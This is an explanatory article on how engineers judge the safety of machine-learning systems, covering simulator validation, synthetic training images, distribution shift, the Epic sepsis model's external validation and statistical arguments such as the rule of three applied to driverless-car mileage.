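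Researchers measure how closely simulations match reality in several ways, according to the 2026 survey. Structural similarity compares a generated image with a matching real one and equals 1 if they are identical. In the small-car experiment, it was 0.21 for simulated images with obstacles and 0.93 for mixed reality. The Fréchet inception distance compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones by passing both through an image-recognition network and measuring the difference between the resulting statistics. Researchers also run the same detector on real and generated images and compare how often it is right. For traffic, they often measure the average distance between simulated and recorded positions.

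The detector comparison comes closest to addressing safety. A score for a whole set of images can hide a rare but dangerous mistake. If a generator erases the pedestrian from one image in a thousand, the statistics of the set hardly change, but that image can no longer test whether a system detects the pedestrian recorded in its label.

Driving logs also record only how others reacted to what a car actually did. A log may show how the driver behind reacted when a car braked gently. If the car under test brakes hard instead, the simulator has to generate a reaction that the log does not contain, so a close match with the recording is no evidence that this reaction is realistic. In their 2026 survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore recommend testing learned simulators on new viewpoints, on the reactions of other road users, and on consistency over time and between sensors. They add that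 the test data should be separate from the data used to train either the simulator or the driving system. If both learned from the same recordings, the same situations may be missing from their training.

### What makes a simulation credible?

To validate a simulation, engineers run matching tests in both worlds and compare the results. A high rate of agreement can be misleading when failures are rare. Suppose engineers run 1,000 tests in both worlds:

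| | Passes on the road | Fails on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 950 | 10 |
| Fails in simulation | 30 | 10 |

The simulator's result matches the road result in 960 tests, or 96 percent, yet the simulator misses half of the real failures. According to the 2026 survey, researchers should report all four numbers and separate routine tests from those near the boundary between passing and failing.

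Engineers can also use such pairs to correct an estimate. Sim2Val, a method that the survey describes, does this with a statistical technique called control variates. In the simplest version, engineers might run 200 tests in both worlds and find that the car fails 6 percent on the road and 4 percent in simulation. They then run 100,000 more simulated tests of the same mix, and the car fails 5 percent. The 200 tests were apparently a little easier than average, so the engineers raise their estimate for the road to

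6 + (5 − 4) = 7 percent.

The method can work with an inaccurate simulator, as long as roughly the same tests are difficult in simulation and on the road. It helps little with failures so rare that none occurs in the 200 pairs.

Repeating a simulated test or adding a second simulator cannot replace physical tests. Running the same test a million times reduces random variation but does not correct errors in the model. Two simulators may give the same result because both contain the same error, such as unrealistically clean camera images.

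Regulators and testing bodies ask for similar comparisons. The UN Economic Commission for Europe, which drafts vehicle rules for many countries, has published guidelines on new assessment methods for automated driving. Lambertenghi and colleagues report in the survey that these guidelines recommend comparing virtual and physical tests, and justifying any use of a simulation beyond the scenarios in which developers validated it. Under this approach, a developer who has compared virtual and physical stops only on dry roads would have to explain why the simulation should also work on wet ones.

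Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars for consumers, combines checks of the simulation model with physical tests. Its protocol lets developers simulate perfect perception within a specified procedure. This can be reasonable for judging how a car brakes or steers once it has located an obstacle, but it does not show whether the car would detect the obstacle, which is where the small conventional car failed.

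Neither approach establishes how many physical comparisons are enough for a particular claim, which the survey lists as an open research question. The comparisons also go out of date. A simulator update can improve accuracy in some conditions and reduce it in others, and a new version of the driving software may depend on details that did not matter before. Engineers then have to work out which earlier comparisons still apply. Repeating them all after every update would be safest but would use up much of the time simulation was supposed to save.

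### Can synthetic images stand in for real ones?

Developers also train and test individual learned components on artificial images, mostly because real images of dangerous situations are scarce. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) propose an argument for when this is acceptable. Their example is a driverless regional train with a network that marks which pixels of a camera image belong to the track.

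The argument has two parts. One is that the network performs about equally well on real and synthetic images:

|*P*(real) − *P*(synthetic)| ≤ ε₁.

Here *P* is the network's average score and ε₁ is the largest difference the engineers will accept. The score is the number of pixels the network marks correctly, divided by the number it marks or should mark. If the track covers 1,000 pixels and the network marks 1,000, of which 900 are correct, the score is 900/1,100, or about 0.82.

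Schnitzer and colleagues consider equal performance insufficient, because the result depends heavily on which images the engineers happen to compare. The network might also reach the same score in different ways, for example by following the rails in photographs and an unnaturally sharp edge of the gravel in synthetic images. The other part of the argument is therefore that the network processes both kinds of image similarly:

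Δ(*A*(real), *A*(synthetic)) ≤ ε₂.

*A* is the distribution of the network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce when it processes an image, and Δ measures the distance between two distributions. If the distance exceeds ε₂, the engineers should doubt the synthetic images even when the scores match.

Both comparisons require image sets that are otherwise alike. If the synthetic set has more rain, the rain may explain a difference in the scores. Schnitzer and colleagues give no general values for ε₁ and ε₂, and leave a team with expertise in AI, safety and railways to set them. They present the argument as an illustration of their method and do not claim that it is enough to rule out problems with synthetic data.

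A large difference in activations can also be harmless. For example, the activations may differ because synthetic gravel is smoother than real gravel, while the network still marks the track correctly. The second test can therefore reject useful images, and engineers would need to check whether the difference affects the output.

The argument that synthetic images resemble real ones is weakest for the images developers need most. They can compare real and synthetic pictures of ordinary track because they have both. For a landslide across the rails, they may have only synthetic pictures, so they have to assume that the similarity they measured on ordinary track also holds for landslides. A few staged scenes on a closed line would test that assumption better than thousands more pictures of ordinary track.

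### Proofs about a simulated world

Simulation normally yields test results, and *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for combining these with proofs. Engineers describe the system's surroundings in Scenic, a programming language for stating which situations can occur and how probable each one is. They divide the system into components and write a contract for each, which states what the component guarantees under which conditions. They support each contract with a proof, simulated tests or an assumption, and the tool calculates what follows for the whole system.

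One case study is of an emergency braking system that must keep a minimum distance from the car ahead. The system measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the middle of the three readings. The study assumes that the radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy for vehicles above a certain width, and that the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy when there is no rain or snow. If both guarantees apply, the radar and laser readings are within a known error of the true distance, so the middle reading is too, whatever the camera's reading is.

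This proof covers 35 percent of the situations in the Scenic program, so the tool can spend all its simulation time on the other 65 percent. After eight hours it showed that the system keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59 percent. Testing the whole system for eight hours without the guarantees gave a lower bound of 91.55 percent. Both bounds hold with 99.8 percent confidence. They apply to the same system, and the first is higher only because the argument for it is better.

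The tool combines components cautiously. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least *p*₁ and *p*₂, both hold together with a probability of at least

*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1.

Vin and colleagues assumed without testing that full braking slows the car by a stated amount at least 99 percent of the time, so even perfect perception could not raise the guarantee above 99 percent. If the true figure on wet roads were 90 percent, the same formula would lower the guarantee by 9 percentage points, and the simulated tests would not reveal the error.

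The guarantee also depends on the sensor specifications and on the probabilities in the Scenic program. Suppose the distance estimate is always accurate within the specifications and 93 percent of the time outside them. With 35 percent of situations inside, it is accurate in

0.35 + 0.65 × 0.93 = 95.5 percent

of all situations. In a rainy city where only 10 percent are inside, the figure falls to 93.7 percent, so the estimate is wrong about 40 percent more often although no component has changed.

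The case study replaces the camera, which is meant to be the system's learned component, with a formula that adds a little random noise to the true distance. The result is therefore no evidence of how a trained network behaves. A real network may make large errors that last several seconds, for instance when the car ahead has an unusual shape. Vin and colleagues state that their test-based guarantees are sound for the simulated system, and they leave extending them to the real system to future work.

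Proofs are becoming faster to write. The researchers took a long time to write the proofs for the braking system by hand, but the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote those for a drone case study of similar complexity in a few minutes, and a proof checker confirmed them. Engineers still have to test the assumptions about brakes and sensors on a track.

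## What can training and test data fail to say about the world?

A learned component's specification consists largely of its training data, so it is harder to examine than a braking formula. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) show why developers cannot just write the specification down. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which excludes people in wheelchairs. A requirement to detect "persons" would include them, but then someone has to define a person in terms that apply to an image. Developers therefore rely on labelled images for much of the definition. Delseny and colleagues conclude that the dataset should meet the same standards as written requirements, such as correctness and completeness. If no image shows a person in a wheelchair, the specification has a gap that a reviewer cannot find by reading written requirements.

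Learning from data reduces the need for models of the world but does not remove it. A network learns from images directly, so it depends less on an engineer's possibly mistaken idea of a street. Images contain details that no engineer would have thought to write down, and broad training can help with unfamiliar places. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared networks on signs from datasets and regions left out of training. CLIP, a network first trained on a huge collection of captioned images, did well on these signs and on rare ones.

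People choose the city, season, camera and hours of driving for a dataset, and the categories that labellers can use. Together these choices amount to a model of the surroundings, even if nobody writes it down. Developers also need an explicit description of the surroundings to check the data against, because the data does not include a list of what is missing. If a million street images include none with fog, only someone who already has fog in mind will check and notice.

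### Conditions that the data leave out

A navy might train a network to classify ships using images from patrols in the Baltic. The network could work well on new images from the Baltic but fail near the equator, where the midday sun is much higher, the haze and the colour of the water are different, and the local fishing boats have other shapes. Training corrects a network's errors only on the training images, which in this case include no tropical scenes. Test images from the same patrols have the same gap, so they would not reveal the problem. Engineers call this distribution shift, a change in how the inputs relate to the data while the classifier stays the same.

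Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, measured a shift of this kind on roads. They trained five object detectors on 12,424 images of clear days and tested them on 3,134 images of fog, rain, snow and night. Their score combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. The largest drop was at night, when one detector lost 62.9 percent of its clear-weather score. The least robust detector overall kept an average of about 69 percent of its score across the four conditions.

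The clear images and the others came from different datasets, so the streets and cameras may have changed along with the weather, and the experiment cannot separate these effects. Mahin and colleagues also found that performance fell most for buses and least for cars. The training images contained about 140,000 cars but only 2,700 buses, which may partly explain this. The result for buses is less certain, however, because the fog images contained only 23 buses.

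A change of city can matter as much as a change of weather. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained a driving system only on data from Boston and tested it in three districts of Singapore. In Boston, its planned path was on average 0.61 metres from the recorded one, and 0.01 percent of its plans led to a collision. In the Singapore districts, the average distance was 1.06 to 1.32 metres and the collision rate was 0.10 to 0.51 percent. The Boston collision rate is so low that the exact ratio between the two cities' rates means little, but the path error also rose by at least 70 percent in every district.

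Collecting more data of the same kind does not solve this. Developers often estimate how much data they need from a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the amount of training data. If the navy's curve has levelled off, more Baltic images will hardly help, but the curve does not show whether images from elsewhere would.

### When only the mix of conditions changes

As with the simulated drives in heavy rain, a total error rate depends on how often each condition occurs, so it can rise even when every condition is in the data. Suppose a detector makes errors on 0.1 percent of images by day and 2 percent by night. Its total error rate is the sum, over all conditions, of

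share of the condition × error rate in that condition.

The shares in actual use make up the operational profile. The table compares the test set with two possible profiles.

| Condition | Error rate | Test set | Operation, half at night | The same, with 1% fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.1% | 90% | 50% | 49.5% |
| Night | 2% | 10% | 50% | 49.5% |
| Fog | 30% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| **Total error** | | **0.29%** | **1.05%** | **1.34%** |

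When half of the real driving is at night, the error rate is more than three times the test result, although the detector has not changed. Engineers who know the real shares of day and night driving can calculate this rate without collecting new images, by giving the night results more weight.

This correction does not work for fog, because the test set has no foggy images and the engineers therefore have no error rate to weight. In the last column, fog makes up only 1 percent of operation but causes more than a fifth of the errors. Whether anyone can put a number on a condition missing from the data is a question for risk estimation. The correction for night also assumes that the nights in the test set resemble those in operation. If the test images show lit city streets and the car drives on unlit country roads, the 2 percent may be wrong.

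Ordinary training tends to make the problem worse because it reduces the average error. The National Academies point out that a learning algorithm can often do this by making more errors in rare cases in return for fewer in common ones. Error rates then tend to be highest for the cases with the least data, so the overall error rate rises when those cases become common. They report that this happens frequently when developers train a medical imaging system at a university hospital and another hospital uses it for a different mix of patients, such as veterans or people from rural areas.

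### A sepsis warning tool outside its developer's data

The best field evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers have repeatedly tested one widely used tool on patients whose records were not used to develop it. Epic Systems, which makes electronic patient record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. It calculates a score from a patient's record and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold, so that they can give early treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

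Researchers usually judge such tools by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63 for the same tool on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. At the threshold examined in the study, the tool flagged a third of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had the condition.

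Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results for the first version from 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65. One team studied nine hospitals and found AUROCs ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The AUROC was lowest in the two hospitals where about 12 percent of patients had sepsis, and highest in two where fewer than 5 percent did. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the tool also did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

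Prediction tools do not always lose accuracy in this way. Patel and colleagues found a combined AUROC of 0.79 for another Epic tool, which predicts whether a patient will deteriorate. This is close to the average of 0.80 in Epic's own results.

The way Epic defined sepsis and its onset may explain part of the sepsis tool's poor results. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the Michigan researchers, who called this definition imprecise and said it was not the one that matters to patients. The researcher added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, since Epic and the researchers had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently.

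The tool also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so in past records an order is a good sign of sepsis. This is a shortcut, like the snow in the pictures of bears. It fails for the patients who most need an alert, because if nobody has noticed their infection yet, their records contain no order for antibiotics.

In 2022, Epic released a second version that addressed these criticisms and let each hospital adjust the tool using its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated this version on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems, all of which had adjusted it beforehand.

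| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 across the sites, and the second did better at every one. Because the new version differed in several ways, the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from local data. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that, when Patel and colleagues published their results, an Epic spokesperson defended the company by saying that the studies had mostly tested first-generation tools and that the current one can be adapted to each site.

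Even an adjusted tool needs local testing. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases, and Emory's results would not have shown this. The researchers also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour (last row of the table), because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour if no blood count is available. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the AUROC of 0.82 does not measure how well the tool works for them.

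### What exactly do the labels mean?

The dispute over billing codes is part of a wider problem, which is that a test can only measure agreement with its labels. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of Epic's tool on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals, where it ran without showing its scores to anyone. They compared the same scores with three established definitions of sepsis.

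| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reports on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 |

With the same patients and the same scores, one of the three definitions counts more than twice as many cases as another, and the AUROC ranges from 0.85 to 0.94 across the definitions. None of them is simply the true one, so a hospital has to decide which patients it wants the alert to find before it can say how well the tool works.

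Labels for road scenes also vary between datasets. Among the traffic-sign datasets that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, two American ones divide signs into 47 and 175 categories. A network trained on the 47-category dataset cannot classify signs as specifically as the other requires. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) explains that a detector may do worse on a new dataset because it fails to recognise the objects or because it gives sensible labels that the new dataset does not use. Only the failure to recognise objects is dangerous in traffic. Engineers who see only the lower score may spend months collecting images when they need to agree on label definitions.

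Individual labellers also make mistakes. If someone forgets to draw a box around a pedestrian in a training image, the network is trained to treat that part of the image as background. In a test image, the same mistake causes a correct detection to be counted as a false alarm. Random mistakes partly average out over many images, but consistent ones do not. If the labellers always skip people behind car windows, the network will learn to skip them too, and the test will score this as correct.

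### Groups hidden inside an average

The AUROC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3 also pools very different groups of patients. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, 68 percent of the encounters were emergency department visits that ended with the patient going home. Very few of these patients had sepsis, and it is comparatively easy to give a low score to someone well enough to leave. The 43,247 patients admitted from the emergency department accounted for about three quarters of the sepsis cases, and among them the AUROC was only 0.75. A ward doctor choosing between admitted patients should expect an AUROC closer to 0.75.

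*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which pedestrian detectors missed children more often than adults and people with darker skin more often than people with lighter skin. Suppose a detector misses 2 percent of adults and 12 percent of children, and children make up 5 percent of the people in the test images. The average miss rate is 2.5 percent, which is close to the rate for adults and hides the much higher rate for children.

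To find such differences, someone has to label each person's group, which is hardest for people far from the camera. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) left small figures out of its search for weak spots because neither people nor a network could reliably tell age or gender at low resolution, and because the effect of size was so strong that it would have hidden all others. This choice was reasonable, but a car travelling at speed has to detect people while they are still small in the image, and the results provide little evidence about differences between groups at that distance.

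### How data go out of date

A dataset records a particular period, and the world keeps changing after the last image or patient record is collected. A city may replace its street lamps, or electric scooters may become common within a year. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, who worked at the car-parts maker DENSO, warned in *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine Learning* (2018) that the difference between test data and operation therefore tends to grow after development ends.

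The tool can cause some of the change itself. A sepsis alert may lead a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics earlier, and the Sepsis-3 criteria use these orders to identify a suspected infection. Alerts can therefore change which patients count as having sepsis in later data, and make the tool look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues considered this possibility in their 2026 study, but sepsis rates at their four sites had stayed close to earlier levels, which suggests the effect was small there.

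Data do not become outdated at a fixed rate. Dutta and colleagues trained their tool on records from early 2023 and tested it from March to August 2024. They calculated its accuracy each week and found no decline. But six months is a short time, and the result does not rule out a sudden change, for example after a new laboratory procedure.

### Should the data match the world?

Data that contains each situation as often as it occurs in reality is sensible for estimating a total error rate, but works badly for finding dangerous weaknesses. Suppose a child runs out between parked cars in one of every 100,000 driving scenes. A random sample of 10,000 scenes has about a 90 percent chance of containing no such child.

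Safety engineers deliberately collect many more examples of dangerous situations than a random sample would contain. This supports a coverage argument, the claim that the data include enough examples of every condition on an explicit list, however rare. The claim that the data match the operational profile is about how often each condition occurs in operation, so data can satisfy either claim without satisfying the other.

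Delseny and colleagues note that nobody can demonstrate that a sample is representative without knowing the distribution it comes from, and nobody fully knows that distribution for street scenes. Arguing that the data cover a list of conditions does not require knowing how often each condition occurs, but the argument is only as complete as the list, which may omit a condition such as standing water.

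Over-representing dangerous situations affects training and testing differently. In training, it changes what the network learns. Suppose there are a million encounters with pedestrians, in 1,000 of which the person is lying on the road, and developers can choose between two networks.

| | Misses of people upright | Misses of people lying down | Total misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 999 of 999,000 | 900 of 1,000 | 1,899 |
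| Network B | 2,997 of 999,000 | 50 of 1,000 | 3,047 |

Training on data that match the real frequencies favours network A, because A makes fewer errors in total. But if a car that misses an upright pedestrian usually detects them a moment later, while a car that misses a person lying down never detects them, network B is much safer. Developers can make training favour B by adding images of people lying down or by making errors on them count for more.

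This also distorts the network's probabilities. Suppose 20 percent of the training images show an obstacle, but in operation only 1 percent do. For an ambiguous image, the network may give a probability of 50 percent, which would be right for the training mix. In operation, the odds of an obstacle before seeing the image are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 4, so the correct probability for the same image is about 4 percent. A car that brakes at 50 percent would often brake when there is no obstacle. Engineers can correct the probabilities with a further set of data, which is called calibration. The National Academies advise that this set should resemble actual use as closely as possible, and say that comparatively little data is enough.

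Test data should also measure the component without shaping it. Developers often split one collection at random into training and test images. Both sets can then contain images from the same drive, and both have the same gaps. Kuwajima and colleagues therefore want engineers to design the test data from the expected operating environment and to set a separate requirement for each condition, so that good results in one condition cannot offset failures in another. In their example, fine days make up 40 percent of the environment, and the component must recognise 90 percent of pedestrians in them. Rainy nights make up 10 percent, with a requirement of 85 percent.

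Engineers can also over-represent rare conditions in a test set, as long as they correct for this when they calculate the overall error rate. In the earlier example, a test set of 10,000 images with 10 percent taken at night would produce about 20 night errors. With 5,000 night images, the engineers could expect about 100, which would give a much more precise estimate of the night error rate. They can then weight that rate by the real share of night driving. If they add the failed test images to the training data, they need new images for the next test.

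It also helps if the test data are independent of the training data. The National Academies recommend that a separate team decide what test data to collect, since it may think of conditions that the developers forgot. Zhao and colleagues used a stricter split for traffic signs. For each target dataset, they retrained the networks without that dataset and, if it came from one region, without any data from that region. This comes closer to testing how a car would perform in a country where it has never driven, though researchers can only hold out regions for which they already have data.

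### From a gap in the data to an accident

Not every gap in the data leads to harm. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) sets out the steps that connect a gap to harm. An invented case with a wheelchair user shows how each step leads to the next.

1. *Cause:* the training data contain hardly any people in wheelchairs.
2. *Insufficiency:* the network has not learned to recognise them reliably. This weakness is present from the day training ends, but it has no effect yet.
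3. *Triggering condition:* a person in a wheelchair crosses the road in front of the car.
4. *Error:* the network does not report a person.
5. *Failure:* the rest of the perception system does not compensate for the error, for instance by comparing the camera with the radar, and the car does not brake.

Engineers can intervene at several points. They can add images to remove the cause, keep the car out of places where the triggering condition is likely, or add a second sensor to catch the error. The steps also show why an average error rate is a poor guide to danger. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5 percent of video frames, and the car fails to brake in time only if it misses the same person in five frames in a row. If the misses are independent, this happens in

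0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003,

or about three encounters in ten million. Now suppose that one pedestrian in a thousand belongs to a group that the detector always misses. The average miss rate rises only from 5 to about 5.1 percent, which a test might not even register. But the car now fails to brake for one pedestrian in a thousand, more than 3,000 times as often as before. Burton accordingly recommends that engineers study how errors are distributed and limit the number of successive errors, as well as the average.

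Burton's scheme organises an analysis, and the paper does not test whether teams that use it build safer systems. The scheme also depends on someone identifying the triggering conditions. For missed pedestrians, Burton's example analysis of a pedestrian detector lists a more balanced training set and a comparison against other sensors. For false alarms caused by distribution shift, it lists only a check in operation for inputs unlike the training data, and no remedy during design. Retraining on local records, as hospitals did with Epic's tool, is one possible remedy before release, but only for a shift that developers expect and have data for.

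## Can the part left out of the analysis be put into numbers?

Engineers who have no test images of fog still need some idea of how badly that gap could mislead them. The same is true of conditions nobody has thought of. Statistics can help more with some kinds of uncertainty than with others.

Even if engineers know that a detector misses exactly 2 percent of pedestrians at night, they cannot predict how many of the next 100 it will miss. It has a 13 percent chance of missing none and a 5 percent chance of missing five or more. More data will not reduce this *chance variation*, but engineers can calculate it.

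Usually they do not know the 2 percent miss rate either. They know what to measure but have not measured it well enough, which is *ignorance of a known quantity*. If the detector misses 20 of 1,000 pedestrians in a night test, the true miss rate is probably between 1.2 and 3.1 percent. If it misses 200 of 10,000, the range narrows to 1.7 to 2.3 percent.

*Situations nobody has listed* are harder to put into numbers. An engineer who has never thought of standing water will not know to measure how often it occurs. Statistics cannot describe such a situation or predict how a system will respond to it. Under some assumptions, though, engineers can estimate how often unlisted situations will occur. A count of failures on real roads also includes failures in any unlisted situations that came up during the count.

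### What does a record without failures show?

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, engineers can set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that the system fails at most once in 1,000 trials. If it failed more often, 3,000 trials would pass without a failure less than 5 percent of the time.

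In 2016 researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, asked whether test-driving could show that driverless cars are safe. In 2013, 32,719 people had died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless fleet's rate is no higher, the fleet would have to drive

3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

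without a death. This seemed out of reach at the time. Susan Paddock, a co-author of the study, told the press that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, as Fortune (2016) reported.

The American death rate has hardly changed since. It was 1.10 per 100 million miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), and at that rate the required distance is 272 million miles. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would require 294 million miles because a lower human death rate is harder to match. The annual rate is the fairer benchmark, since the rate for the first half of 2025 was also below the rate for the full year.

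Driverless fleets have now covered such distances. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It adds about 50 million miles each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so it must have passed 272 million in the first days of July.

Whether these miles were free of failures depends on what counts as a failure. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo car, one each in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. The Dallas crash happened in August 2026, after the 271.3 million miles were driven. If the other two count as failures, the 3 in the rule becomes about 6.3, and Waymo would need about 570 million miles to show that its rate is no higher than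 1.10.

But that calculation mixes deaths with vehicles in fatal crashes. A two-car collision that kills one person adds one death to the national total, although two vehicles were in a fatal crash. Counting every fatal crash involving a Waymo therefore requires a higher human benchmark. Waymo also advises against using a national average, because crash rates vary greatly from place to place. It acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles for a separate result on deaths.

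Waymo's record is much more conclusive for crashes that cause a serious injury or death. The company calculates that its cars had 55 fewer of these crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is a 95 percent reduction, which implies about 58 crashes for human drivers and three for Waymo. The 95 percent upper confidence bound for three crashes in 271.3 million miles is about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate of 0.21, so chance cannot plausibly explain the difference.

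### How often will something new turn up?

Another method estimates how often a system will meet something that is not yet in its records. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose a fleet logs 10,000 encounters with other road users, and someone sorts them by type, such as "cyclist overtaking on the right" or "person chasing a hat". If 40 types occur exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is that

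40 / 10,000 = 0.4 percent

of future encounters will be of types not yet seen.

We can see why by taking one encounter out of the log and treating it as the next one to arrive. Its type would be new only if no other encounter in the log had that type, which is true of 40 of the 10,000 encounters.

The estimate assumes that encounters are independent and that future ones come from the same mix as those in the log. Both assumptions can easily fail on a road. If the software logs the same runaway horse in thirty successive video frames, horses count as seen thirty times instead of once, and the estimate comes out too low. If the fleet moves to another city, the mix changes. The estimate also depends on how finely people divide encounters into types. If they distinguish cyclists by jacket colour, many more types will occur only once, and the estimated share of new types will rise even though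 the streets are the same.

Even a good estimate of how often new types of encounter occur does not measure how much harm they could cause. On average, four of the next 1,000 encounters would be of new types. All four might be people in unusual costumes, whom the car avoids like anyone else, or one might be a cable hanging across the road at windscreen height.

A cautious engineer could count every encounter of a new type as a failure, which would add 0.4 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. The engineer might still be able to claim that the car handles 99 percent of encounters correctly, but not that it fails only once in a million encounters. Even a single new type that occurred once in 10,000 encounters would be enough to rule out the second claim.

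### A model with thousands of small cells

A fleet's average can hide large differences between places and conditions. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* describes an independent study of Waymo by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the American car insurers' research institute. Over 50 million miles, the cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, but in Austin they had 4 percent more.

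Several methods estimate a failure rate for each part of the operating world separately, then weight the results by the operational profile. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) does this on a very fine scale to estimate the probability that a trained classifier will get the next input wrong. The paper's example is a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points on a square into two classes that could stand for red and green traffic lights.

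1. They divide the square into cells so small that all the points in a cell should belong to the same class. The closest two points of different classes were 0.004013 apart, so they chose cells with sides of 0.004, which gave 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. They estimate how often an input will fall into each cell. To do this, they place a smooth hump over every recorded point and add up the humps.
3. They decide which class is correct in each cell, feed the network random points from the cell and count the share it gets wrong. If a cell contains recorded points, their label is taken as correct. If it is empty, the network's own majority answer is taken as correct. If it contains points of both classes, they assume that the network is always wrong there.
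4. They weight each cell's error rate by how often inputs fall into the cell, and add up the results.

They also combine the uncertainty of all these estimates into an upper bound on the total. The table shows the results for the Siemens data and two other artificial data sets.

| Data | Error rate on test points | Average of all cells | Weighted by the profile | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
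| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

In the Siemens data, weighting raises the error rate by nearly two thirds, because inputs are most common near the border between the two classes, where the network makes most of its mistakes.

The upper bounds are harder to believe. If the test points came from the operational profile, the error rate on them is a direct estimate of the same quantity, and for the sparse data it is almost ten times the upper bound. Dong and colleagues attribute the low cell averages to the network's robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the network's answer. Their treatment of empty cells probably contributes too. If a network gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell, the model records no errors there because the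 answers agree. They acknowledge that this treatment relies on a strong assumption if a network performs very poorly in some regions, and suggest paying people to label such cells.

The bounds are narrow because they cover only the uncertainty of the estimates within the model, not the possibility that one of its seven stated assumptions is false. One assumption is that the recorded data match the operational profile, which Dong and colleagues expect to fail often because developers usually collect balanced training data. They also find it hard to justify the assumption that the estimates for different cells are independent.

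Images contain far too many numbers for a complete grid of cells, so Dong and colleagues compress each recorded image to a few numbers (eight for their underwater robot), estimate the profile from the compressed data, and test small variations of a random sample of the recorded images. The result therefore describes only the surroundings of recorded images and leaves out the empty cells, where an unlisted situation would be.

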